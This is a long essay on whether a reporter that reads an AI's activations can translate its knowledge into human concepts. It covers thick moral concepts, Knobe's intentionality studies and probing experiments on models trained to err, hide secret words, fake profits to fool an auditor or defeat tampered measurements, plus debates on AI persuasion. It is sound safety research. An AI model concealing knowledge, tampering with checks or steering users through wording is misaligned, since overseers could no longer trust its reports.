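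The last objection comes from McDowell's own account, in which people who use a concept in the same way share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Tsu gives an example from Chinese tradition, in which an elderly man puts on colourful costumes and dances for his even older parents. People who grew up with the tradition see this as filial piety. A foreigner could notice everything that several performances have in common and still not know why anyone calls the dance pious.

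This is the most important objection for translation, because people don't learn from labels alone. A child who learns "cruel" has been teased, has felt left out and can guess how a mistreated dog feels. Her learning the word from a few dozen examples is therefore weak evidence that a machine could learn it from the same examples. A pattern may exist, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue, but an outsider may still be unable to find it, as McDowell argues.

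This can happen even without values. The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu points out that whether they count as similar depends on the measure of similarity. A learner that had seen only jadeite and sorted stones by chemistry would leave out nephrite, while one that sorted them by appearance might include it. Neither learner could determine from the labels which measure to use.

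A more modest view than McDowell's or his opponents' is that people's skill with moral concepts is broad but limited. Some philosophers hold that anyone who judges new cases reliably must rely on a finite number of considerations that interact in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the reply that moral wisdom can be a broad skill and still fail in utterly novel circumstances. If so, a learner that copied the skill perfectly would fail in those circumstances too.

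### Where the missing information could come from

The outsider has trouble because he sees only the acts. A learner that also has data about people may be able to find the pattern. Cruel acts may have in common how informed people react to them, and a predictor can learn facts about reactions. Väyrynen observes that a concept tied to human responses is shapeless only if nobody can specify the relevant responses without evaluative language. "What most people would object to on hearing the details" is a factual description, though it may not match "cruel" exactly. A translator could then learn the values involved as facts about human behaviour, as with "chair".

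Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest how much of this information a thick concept might need. In their analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, to call a distribution of goods just is to say that

it is good, and it has some properties X, Y and Z, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good

The meaning of "just" doesn't specify X, Y and Z, so an egalitarian and a libertarian can mean the same thing by the word and apply it to different distributions. The analysis of courage contains a second evaluation. A courageous person accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so we need to know what counts as a good to tell even roughly which acts could be courageous.

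On this account, part of a thick concept is factual and part depends on people's values. A translator can handle "accepts a risk of harm" as a factual matter, but has to ask people, or learn from them, which goals are worth the risk. The account implies, as McDowell claims, that the outsider would fail. It also explains why, without making "courageous" a mysterious fusion of fact and value, and it allows a translator to locate the part that depends on values.

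Väyrynen doubts that the outsider's failure has anything to do with values. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" without relying on the idea of a horse or of red. The same seems true of "painful", and of biologists' terms for the structure of organisms, since the same structure can develop even after a gene has been removed. These words also cover things that an outsider couldn't group together using only other words. So even if "cruel" can't be defined without the idea of cruelty, that may just be an example of a general fact about language.

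Roberts would reply that "animal" differs from "cruel" because animals all share the factual property of being animals, even if they have no simple chemical feature in common. In her interpretation of McDowell, cruel acts share only an evaluative property. Her reply shows where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't settle whether cruelty is evaluative in that sense. Väyrynen's argument implies that a translator's failure to extend a word to new cases wouldn't by itself be evidence that the word depends on values, since the translator might fail with "horse" for the same reasons.

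The two kinds of word may still differ in how easily a learner can fill gaps in its data. Facts constrain one another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, borrows Nicholas Rescher's example of a grid of nine squares containing a single x. Someone who knows that the x is not in the first row, the third row or the middle square on the right can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Language models could in principle use such connections to repair missing or false statements in their training data. But some philosophers hold that values conflict and don't form one coherent system. If they are right, Queloz argues, models will find it harder to go beyond their data about values. For example, a thousand facts about the positions of objects in a vault would probably help a model locate one more, but a thousand verdicts on when honesty was tactless might not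 settle the next case.

### The chairman and the environment

Thick concepts are openly evaluative, so a designer could keep them out of the questions a reporter answers. This wouldn't be enough if values also affect words that look factual. The best-known evidence that they do is a short 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe.

Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and wants only to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally,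 while only 23 per cent of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally.

The chairman knows the same amount in both stories and cares equally little. The obvious difference is that one side effect is bad and the other good. In 2018, Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychological findings in laboratories around the world. Nearly 8,000 people answered questions about the chairman, and their answers differed between the two stories by at least as much as in the original study.

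In 2008, Knobe and Ben Fraser found something similar for causation. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants are allowed to take, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did, although each had taken one pen.

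The broken rule needn't be a moral one. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch it. When both do, people say the other wire caused the short circuit, though nobody thinks it did anything morally wrong.

Even "normal" seems to combine fact and value. In 2017, Adam Bear and Knobe asked people about quantities such as the hours of television someone watches in a day. Some people gave the average amount, some the ideal and some the normal. The normal amount usually fell between the other two. An AI that translated "normal" as "average" would be slightly but systematically wrong about what people mean.

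### Rival explanations

Knobe thinks that these judgements reveal how the concepts themselves work. With Dean Pettit, he compared "intentionally" to "cold". Coffee at room temperature is cold, but beer at the same temperature isn't, because people expect coffee to be hot. Similarly, people may call a side effect intentional if

a > d

where a is how favourable the agent's attitude to the side effect is, and d is the attitude that people treat as the default. They expect a decent person to be against harming the environment, so d is low for harm and the chairman's indifference exceeds it. They expect some enthusiasm for helping, so d is higher and the same indifference falls short. On this view, people who give different answers about the two chairmen are using the word correctly.

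Others think the answers are mistakes. Mark Alicke found in 1992 that people considered a speeding driver more of a cause of an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was going to hide a present for his parents. Alicke's explanation is that wanting to blame someone distorts judgements about what that person did. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional because the other answer would sound like an excuse for the chairman. On either view, values influence people's answers but are not part of the concept.

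A third group of explanations needs no moral judgement. Edouard Machery told people about a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. When the seller said that it now cost a dollar more, 95 per cent thought that the man paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the seller said that it came with a free commemorative cup, only 45 per cent thought that he got the cup intentionally. Paying a dollar isn't immoral, so Machery concluded that people treat a cost as intentional if someone accepts it to get a benefit, and that they see environmental harm as a cost. Chandra Sripada and Sara Konrath proposed instead that people infer different things about the chairman's deeper values and judge whether the outcome fits the kind of person he is.

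Another of Knobe's experiments makes it doubtful that people's judgments of intention depend on their own approval. In this story, the head of a company in Nazi Germany adopts a profitable change without caring that it breaks a racial identification law. Most people said that he broke the law intentionally. When the change complied with the law, most said that he did not comply intentionally. The participants presumably thought that breaking such a law was good, so they seem to have responded to the existence of a rule. An AI could learn that a society has a rule without endorsing it.

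Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann pointed to an ambiguity in the causal question "Who caused the problem?", which can mean "Whose action led to it?" or "Who is accountable for it?" If people are answering the second question, their answers should depend on rules, and the experiments don't show that judgments about whose action led to the problem also depend on rules.

### What a translator should copy

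The explanations differ on what a correct translation would be. If Knobe is right, a reporter that gives the same answer about both chairmen has the wrong meaning for the English word "intentionally". If Alicke is right, a reporter that gives different answers has learned a human bias, as ARC's human simulator would. If Machery is right, the reporter should learn to give different answers, but for that it needs only information about what people count as a cost. All of them can account for the 82 and 23 per cent, so a designer can't work out from the labels alone which reporter she wants.

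She can avoid much of the difficulty by asking narrower questions. A reporter could state that the chairman foresaw the harm, didn't want it for its own sake and would have gone ahead anyway. It could also state that the receptionist would still have had a pen if either person had not taken one. People on every side of the dispute can accept these answers and then decide for themselves whether "intentionally" or "cause" applies.

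In 2023, Nie and colleagues also tested language models on such stories, taken from 24 cognitive science papers about causal and moral judgement, and compared the models' answers with people's. The newer models agreed with people more often overall, but they gave different weights than people did to the factors the original experimenters had varied, such as whether someone broke a rule. Those models are several generations old, so the mismatches are a poor guide to how current models would answer. Even perfect agreement would leave the main question open, because a model could reproduce people's answers whether those answers express a concept or a bias.

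These experiments concern what someone intended, what caused an event and what is normal, all of which involve comparison with how things are supposed to go. None of them tests a claim like "the diamond is in the vault", which involves no such comparison, at least while the vault is intact. People should agree about where the diamond is whether they want a thief to succeed or fail. Extending the results from "intentionally" to "diamond" would take separate evidence, such as an experiment in which people classify the same stone differently depending on whether slaves mined it.

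The results apply more directly to questions about causes, such as how a strawberry came about, which ARC hoped would help with borderline cases. Suppose a thief gets into the SmartVault because a guard left his post and a door was unlocked for a scheduled delivery. Both were necessary, but people would probably say that the guard caused the theft. A reporter could get the physics right and still name the door. To give the answer people expect, it would need information about which of the two was supposed to happen.

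## Experiments on carrying answers from easy cases to hard ones

Researchers can't tell by argument alone whether a reporter trained on cases people can check would name the guard or the door in a case people can't check, so they have to train one and test it. In an ideal experiment, they would know the true answers and could score the reporter against them. The model would also represent things the labellers can't see, because otherwise a human simulator would score as well as a direct translator. Some cases would also test the limits of the concept, as the mirror-image dog does for "healthy".

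When it is unclear whether a concept applies to a case, an experiment has no right answer to score against until people decide how far the concept extends. Nearly all the experiments so far use cases where researchers already know the right answer, so nobody has to make that decision. These experiments show whether researchers can still read a settled fact out of a model when conditions change. A good translation requires this, but the results don't show whether translation needs values.

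### Looking for truth without labels

An early method, contrast-consistent search, tries to find what a language model represents as true without any labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

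[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term penalises a probe that assigns 50 per cent to everything.

The probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and probes trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. The method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and probes trained on the correct labels. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the activations apparently still contained the right answers. Most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers,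 so this evidence comes from a single model.

Logical consistency is a value-neutral standard, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that it doesn't single out truth. Suppose p⁺ is 1 if a question contains the letter "k" and 0 if it doesn't, and p⁻ is the opposite. The quantity above is then exactly zero, and the same holds for any other yes-or-no property of the question. In practice, which property a probe finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

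To demonstrate this, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review that the probe was supposed to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. This is worryingly similar to ARC's human simulator. A model trained to follow instructions showed the effect less clearly unless the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

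### Models trained to give wrong answers

Labels from easy cases can rule out "Banana", and in 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues tested how far such labels generalize. They trained "quirky" language models that make systematic errors whenever a certain keyword appears in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts where the model answers truthfully and applied them to prompts where the keyword makes it err. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

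The best probes recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than any in their training. If the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.5 in untruthful ones, recovering 75 per cent of the gap would mean a score of 0.8. A detector of unusual mechanisms also flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, though such detectors have not worked on every model and task.

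This is good evidence that labels on easy questions can lead to correct answers on harder ones that the model gets wrong. It is weaker evidence about models whose errors arise in other ways, because the errors here came from a little extra training, which probably left the model's older knowledge in place. The hard questions were also just more difficult examples of the same kind, with settled answers, so they did not test cases where it is unclear how human concepts apply.

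A difference in difficulty alone can be a serious obstacle. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained language models on one level at a time. The further the test questions were in difficulty from the training questions, the less the training helped, whether it went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. These models were learning to do tasks, not to report on another model's activations, so the result bears on reporters only indirectly.

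### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a much closer analogue of the SmartVault. Their vault is a list in a short computer program, and the diamond is an item in the list. Lines of code written for a protector and a robber act on the vault, and three measurements follow: the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest item, and whether the printed description of the vault includes "Diamond". In one program, some lines rig the vault to report the right shine and description, and then the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

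The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code. They then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds, using 5,000 trusted programs, which had no tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. A tenth of the untrusted programs passed every measurement although the diamond was gone, but the researchers trained the detector without labels identifying these programs. A detector's score was the probability that it ranked a program with a real diamond above one that only appeared to have one.

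One technique uses failed tampering. If the hardness measurement is right but the description is wrong, something has probably interfered, even if nobody knows what. A probe can learn to recognise programs that produce such mismatches, and may then also recognise tampering that falsified all the measurements at once.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. On a dataset of stories in which an AI plans either to earn a profit or to fool its auditor, looking for signs of tampering worked best. It still fell well short of the probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. Some detectors trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, ranking faked profits above real ones. No technique clearly improved on the baselines on a dataset about whether computer functions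 are correct, but that result is hard to interpret because the model could barely predict the measurements. The tampering in all these tests was fixed in advance, so they don't show how well a detector would work against an AI learning to evade it.

In this experiment, the truth is known and the measurements can differ from the facts. But the experiment doesn't test a concept in cases where its meaning is unclear, because Roger and colleagues define the diamond as safe if the list contains an item of type "Diamond" at the end. If the robber swapped the original for another item of the same type, the diamond would still count as safe, though its owner might call it a theft. The definition thus settles in advance the kind of question that carbon-14 raised for the diamond maximiser.

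### What newer probes detect

More recent experiments give further reasons to distrust a probe that does well on familiar cases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not". From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC of about zero. Such a probe would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, perhaps because it responds to the association between the two places. Tests on statements without "not" would not have revealed this failure, which disappeared in the middle layers.

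*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail even when a different linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations. To find out what a probe measures, the paper recommends testing it on cases where the things it might be measuring disagree, with controls that separate a change in the probe from a change in the activations.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, set up many such disagreements. They compared methods that use no labels with probes trained on the easy task of deciding which of two numbers is larger. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, most methods' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. They also tested the methods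 on whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding easy labels to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

A broader set of labels may help more. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. It failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all these kinds of cases together did well on each of them. The activations therefore contained a direction that works for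 every kind, but training on the easy cases alone did not find it.

Ying and colleagues count these changed answers as lies because the model had answered differently without the user's influence. That is reasonable if the model still represents its first answer as true. But the user's message may have changed what the model represents as true, just as a student may honestly change her mind when she hears that someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with her. In that case, a truth probe that detected no lie would be correct. To tell which happened, researchers would need evidence of what the model represents as true after reading the user's message.

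### Shared values and private preferences

The ethical statements in that experiment bear more directly on the question about values. They describe conduct that most people judge alike, such as telling a jury the correct information. A probe trained on statements about geography or logic could sort them fairly well, although its labels contained no moral judgements. A language model may therefore already represent widely shared moral judgements in a form that a probe trained on factual labels can detect. This supports the idea that a predictor can supply information about values that the labels leave out. However, the experiment doesn't show whose judgement such a probe would follow when people disagree, because the dataset contains no contested cases.

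*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested the opposite extreme, a preference that a model has no way of knowing. In each pair of poems, an imaginary reader preferred the one that mentioned the sun. The method had to work out which poem was better without any labels, by looking for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. It did no better than guessing, as the researchers had expected. A few labelled pairs would probably be enough to convey the preference, since "mentions the sun" is a simple rule, but the method could not discover it without them.

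Most disputed concepts fall between widely shared ones, such as telling a jury the truth, and personal ones, such as liking poems about the sun. For example, people agree about health in ordinary cases and have written plenty about it, but a particular person may care about one part of it for her own reasons.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

Other researchers train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give clues to a secret word without using it. The word does not appear in the model's prompt or training data. Questioning the model and examining its activations each recovered the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this work to three families of models, one of which conceals the user's gender,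 and found that both kinds of technique helped auditors uncover the secrets.

The newest reporters answer in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. When given the activations of a model that was hiding the word "tree", the oracle identified both the word and the model's goal, although the oracle had not been trained on any closely similar task. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found faults in the usual training data and in one of the training tasks. It recommends using better conversations and activations from several layers and positions.

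Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. One language model describes the original model's activations in English, and a second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions are readable, informative, and can mention concepts that researchers did not anticipate. But they also make false claims about the text the original model was reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training. A likely reason is that training rewards any description from which the second model can rebuild the activations. A false sentence can be as useful for this as a true one if the second model has learned which activations it stands for.

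In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model made something up without saying so. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some of them worse. Adding activations from other layers and positions, along with other changes, improved the results and reduced the number of false claims.

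These experiments bear on whether a reporter can reveal something a model represents but doesn't state. They are encouraging for ARC's programme because the oracle worked on a model unlike those it was trained on. But a secret word is easy to check, and nobody has to decide what counts as the word "tree". A fluent explainer might also describe an unfamiliar situation in familiar terms. If the activations represented a mirror-image dog, the explainer might naturally describe it as "a healthy dog", which could mislead the owner.

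### Recognising when not to answer

Reporters that refuse unclear questions could avoid many of these errors, but recognising an unclear question is a separate skill. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading language models on questions they should decline to answer and found that the models struggled on most of its datasets. Larger models did no better. The hardest cases included questions with insufficient evidence, false assumptions or no generally agreed answer. Training models to reason made them more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining.

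*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in more recent models. The seven models it compared tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, and wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Comparison with versions that lacked the reasoning training suggested that this training was responsible. A plausible explanation is that such training mostly uses problems that have an answer, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer them. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention, so the weakness need not be permanent. However, those training experiments used models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, which may be a poor guide to the strongest systems.

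Detectors that read activations have similar trouble. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to be done. A good detector would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores in between, so nearly all the variation in its scores would come from maths. If the scores varied as much for the political claims as for the solutions, maths would account for half. The share was below 60 per cent for every method that lacked labels for these cases, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Their scores therefore did little to show that a political claim was a different sort of question.

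The same experiments included sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. At 0.75, a detector would rank a malicious sequence as safer than a harmless one about a quarter of the time. This is discouraging for the approach of learning what is normal from safe cases and flagging everything else. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

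Abstention benchmarks mostly test whether a model notices that a question lacks information, such as a number in a maths problem, or has no agreed answer. A strained concept is harder to notice because nothing is missing from the question. Asked "Is the dog healthy?", a model could have every fact about the mirror-image dog and still not recognise that "healthy" no longer covers what the dog's owner cares about.

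### An experiment that could separate the positions

None of these experiments requires a reporter to extend a concept to a case where informed people would have to decide what it covers. The political claims come closest, but people disagreed about them from the start. A better test would use a concept that people disagree about only in new cases.

Researchers could simulate a population of invented animals and train a predictor on everything in the simulation, including hormones, infections and births. Since the animals are invented, the training data can't include people's opinions of them. Volunteers would watch videos and label each animal "healthy" or "not healthy". Half the volunteers would be breeding the animals and half would be keeping them as pets. In the easy set, every lively animal would also live long and be able to have young, so breeders and pet owners would give the same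 labels.

In some of the new cases, a stimulant makes a dying animal look lively. Everyone who knew this would call the animal unhealthy, so these cases test whether the reporter goes beyond what the videos show. In others, a treatment leaves an animal lively and long-lived but sterile. Breeders may well call it unhealthy, while pet owners may not mind. The researchers explain all the facts to both groups and record their verdicts before anyone sees the reporter's answers. They ask again a week later, because a reporter shouldn't be expected to match verdicts that people don't repeat. They also train a probe on the true facts to confirm that the predictor represents fertility.

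As with the two meanings of "healthy" that fitted the dog owner's labels, identical easy labels give both groups the same reporter, so whenever they disagree its answer is wrong for one of them. If they disagree about a share d of the test cases, and the reporter answers every case, its accuracy averaged over the two groups is at most

1 − d/2

With 200 test cases and 40 disagreements, the limit is 90 per cent overall and 50 per cent on the disputed cases. To do better, a reporter needs information about the groups, and the experiment would show where it can get it. One version could train the predictor on recordings of what breeders and pet owners do with their animals, while keeping the labels the same. If the reporter then followed each group's verdicts, what the predictor learned about human behaviour would have made up for what the labels lack. Another version could add answers to direct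 questions, such as whether fertility matters, and test how many answers the reporter needs and whether they still help with the next new treatment.

Testing ARC's division of labour requires a different version of the experiment, in which the reporter never uses the word "healthy". Volunteers ask narrow factual questions, get truthful answers and choose between treatments. The researchers then compare these choices with the ones the same people make after a full explanation. If breeders think to ask about fertility, factual answers are enough. If they keep choosing the treatment that sterilises their animals, they failed to ask something that mattered, even though every answer they got was true.

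The results could also favour the value-neutral view if the reporter may abstain when liveliness and fertility no longer occur together. To check that it abstains because the concept no longer clearly applies, and not just because the animal is unfamiliar, the researchers should include a treatment that only turns the fur blue. Flint and colleagues would expect a reporter without information about values to treat blue fur and sterility alike. Confident answers about the blue animals and abstention on the sterile ones would be evidence against their claim that knowing when to abstain requires information about values.

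## How much of human values a translation would need

If the reporter in that experiment failed by treating sterile animals no differently from blue ones, it would need information about what people want, but perhaps only one answer from the breeders about fertility. Other concepts seem to require far more of this information. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Humean degree of freedom*, uses that name for any label or quantity that depends on the choice of a utility function. His example is "important impact". An effect is important if it changes something one cares about, so someone who tells an AI to list the important impacts of an action is asking for a calculation that involves her preferences, which may be complex and hard to convey.

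Write x for what the AI predicts if nobody acts and y for what it predicts if someone does. It could report an impact as important when

|u(y) − u(x)| > t

for some threshold t. The AI can supply x and y, but u and t have to come from a person. If a new bypass would displace a colony of newts and put a café out of business, a naturalist and the café's owner could accept the same predictions and still draw up different lists.

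Whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds is also a Humean degree of freedom, but a tiny one with two settings, while "important" could cover everything a person cares about. Yudkowsky counts both kinds among the "reflectively consistent" degrees of freedom, so an AI with the wrong setting could think indefinitely without finding a mistake to correct.

### Whether safety has to come through values

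Some researchers hope to work out how to make a powerful AI do any task safely before giving it human values. Yudkowsky's test task is to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level, on a plate without killing everyone as a side effect. Armstrong agrees that an AI that managed this would probably be aligned, but he doubts that an AI could do it without already having human values.

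His reason is that a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world. It might order supplies, people will react to its existence, and even tiny disturbances eventually change the weather. People want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but Armstrong argues that human values determine which effects count as large or dangerous. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass it moves, that effect is far larger than killing every human being, but nobody would want the AI to kill everyone to prevent it.

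People also care little about which strangers meet and have children, but a great deal about who controls a new technology. If the AI builds tiny robots to copy the strawberry, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use them afterwards. Armstrong concludes that the AI must learn human values from the start, including how to extrapolate human concepts to new situations. He thinks that skill in extrapolation and some basic information about values would be almost enough for alignment.

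One commenter argued that people leave the weather to luck because they can't control it, not because they are indifferent to it. An AI that wants an apple to fall off a table might see that running a fan for a few minutes would do it, but also that the moving air would eventually steer a hurricane towards a city. A person using the same fan couldn't foresee the hurricane, so she wouldn't have to consider it. Armstrong replied that people would hardly mind if the same weather came six days later. Both points seem right. An AI that predicts more has more side effects to judge, but many of them fall into large groups that one rule can cover.

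### A well-motivated assistant

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, but thought little followed from this. He argued that any superintelligent AI will contain some information about values, and that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal. He saw no reason developers must build in all human values, including verdicts on exotic philosophical cases. His standard was what a well-motivated person would do when working for someone else.

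Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when both would take the world into unknown territory. Shah answered that it should act as a good personal assistant would, describing both possibilities truthfully and asking, or making its best guess if there is no time to ask. He expected that whenever a competent AI lacked some information about values, the situation would be unlikely to arise, the AI could ask, or the mistake wouldn't matter much. Asking first would avoid both of the failures he gave as examples, in which one AI injects its user with heroin because she will then want more, and another guesses that she would rather stay on Earth and makes it impossible for her to leave.

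Another participant compared two requests that a woman might make of her assistant. She might ask for as much help as possible, as long as the assistant never does anything she would consider catastrophic and does nothing when in doubt. Or she might ask it to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximize it. The first request seems manageable, because the assistant can stick to actions that several kinds of evidence show to be acceptable. With the second, a single misunderstanding could be disastrous.

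Armstrong thought that even to make tea safely, an AI would need to know so much about acceptable trade-offs that little would be left to specify. The other participant replied that Armstrong was confusing what the AI has to learn with what people have to tell it. An AI could learn from videos what most people regard as uncontroversial. More complicated customs would take more videos, but people would still have to single out only one concept, "what most people regard as uncontroversial", and make the AI respect it.

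This is a good reply to the claim that people have to write down everything they value. But it works only if that one concept can be found in the AI's world-model, which is ontology identification again. Another commenter warned that an AI searching for plans that met a written standard of acceptability would find some that met it but broke unwritten rules.

### Cases where asking may not help

Wei Dai gave several examples to argue against relying on the assistant's questions. In one, a friend sends a woman a new moral argument that bears on a decision she is about to make. Her AI suspects that a hostile AI has manipulated the friend. Shah thought her AI should explain its suspicion and let her decide whether to read the message. Dai replied that unless AIs can tell sound philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, incautious people will be taken in by such messages, and cautious people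 will have to stop discussing philosophy with anyone.

Shah suggested that the AI could point out that the argument is one-sided, tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one. That would help against a single clever letter. Dai objected that the AI's counterarguments might also be persuasive but bad.

In another case, a man asks his AI to make him permanently faithful to his religion. Shah was content for the AI to warn the man and then help him, since it would not be terrible if a few people locked in bad values. Dai feared that more than a few would do it, because if locking in one's values earned admiration from a group, other members might do the same to keep their standing.

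Dai also imagined AIs that gain an advantage by merging, each contributing its user's utility function. A user who can't state her utility function must either stay out and fall behind, or join and risk permanently losing part of what she values. Shah thought the AIs could instead agree on a procedure, such as giving each person points to spend on the decisions that matter most to her. She would then need an opinion about each decision, but not a complete utility function.

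In the last case, an attacker threatens to create vast numbers of simulated people and make them suffer unless a man hands over most of his resources. Shah hoped that laws would prevent this. He also denied that the man's problem was a failure to know human values, since the man knows he doesn't want the suffering. Dai answered that uncertainty about values makes the man easier to threaten. If he knew that happiness could outweigh suffering, he could keep his resources and create enough happy people to make up for the suffering. He can't rely on that response if he suspects that only suffering counts. Shah granted that full knowledge of human values could help here in a way that having an AI merely try to do what its user wants could not.

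Shah and Dai disagreed more about how often such cases would cause a catastrophe than about what would happen in them. Shah estimated, with numbers he called very fake, that failed alignment was a hundred times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential risk. Dai put the ratio between one and five.

### When the wording decides the answer

Many questions get the same answer however they are worded. A breeder asked whether a treatment should leave her animals fertile, for example, will presumably say yes however the assistant puts it. Other answers depend on the wording. People are more willing to have an operation when told that 90 in 100 patients survive than when told that 10 in 100 die. A doctor who knows this can partly determine a patient's answer through wording. An AI that could predict every reaction could determine the answer almost completely, even if everything it told the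 patient was true.

Shah considered a case where the person's answer depends on the order of the questions. He would have the AI ask her how she wants to be consulted, and choose at random or take an average if that didn't settle the matter. Asking about the procedure works for the operation, since most patients would ask for both figures. It fails if her answer about the procedure also depends on the wording. Averaging then requires a list of the presentations that count, and including a propagandist's leaflets would change the average. To draw up the list, someone has to decide which of the arguments that would sway her deserve to, which is a question for metaphilosophy. Deference therefore needs metaphilosophy when the answer depends on the presentation, the stakes are high and people have no agreed standard of fair presentation.

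Dai reaches a similar conclusion from a broader argument that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly. Developers might answer them in advance, give AIs an explicit theory of good philosophical reasoning, or have AIs learn such reasoning from people. Humanity might also pause before settling space and think for thousands of years. Or AIs might defer to their users and keep them safe until enough users have found the answers. Dai doubts that this last plan works by itself, because the questions an AI asks its users might corrupt them while they are still thinking.

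Shah proposed that people and an obedient AI could work out a theory of corrupting questions together, and that the AI could hold back any doubtful question until the theory was ready. Dai answered that finding the theory is itself a philosophical problem. An engineer who gets bad advice from an AI will eventually see a machine fail, but philosophy has no comparable test. Without a theory of good philosophical reasoning, people might not be able to tell whether the AI was helping or misleading them. Shah agreed that relying on AIs to pick up philosophical ability by luck would be risky, but he expected AIs to resemble humans in their mix of abilities and remained fairly optimistic.

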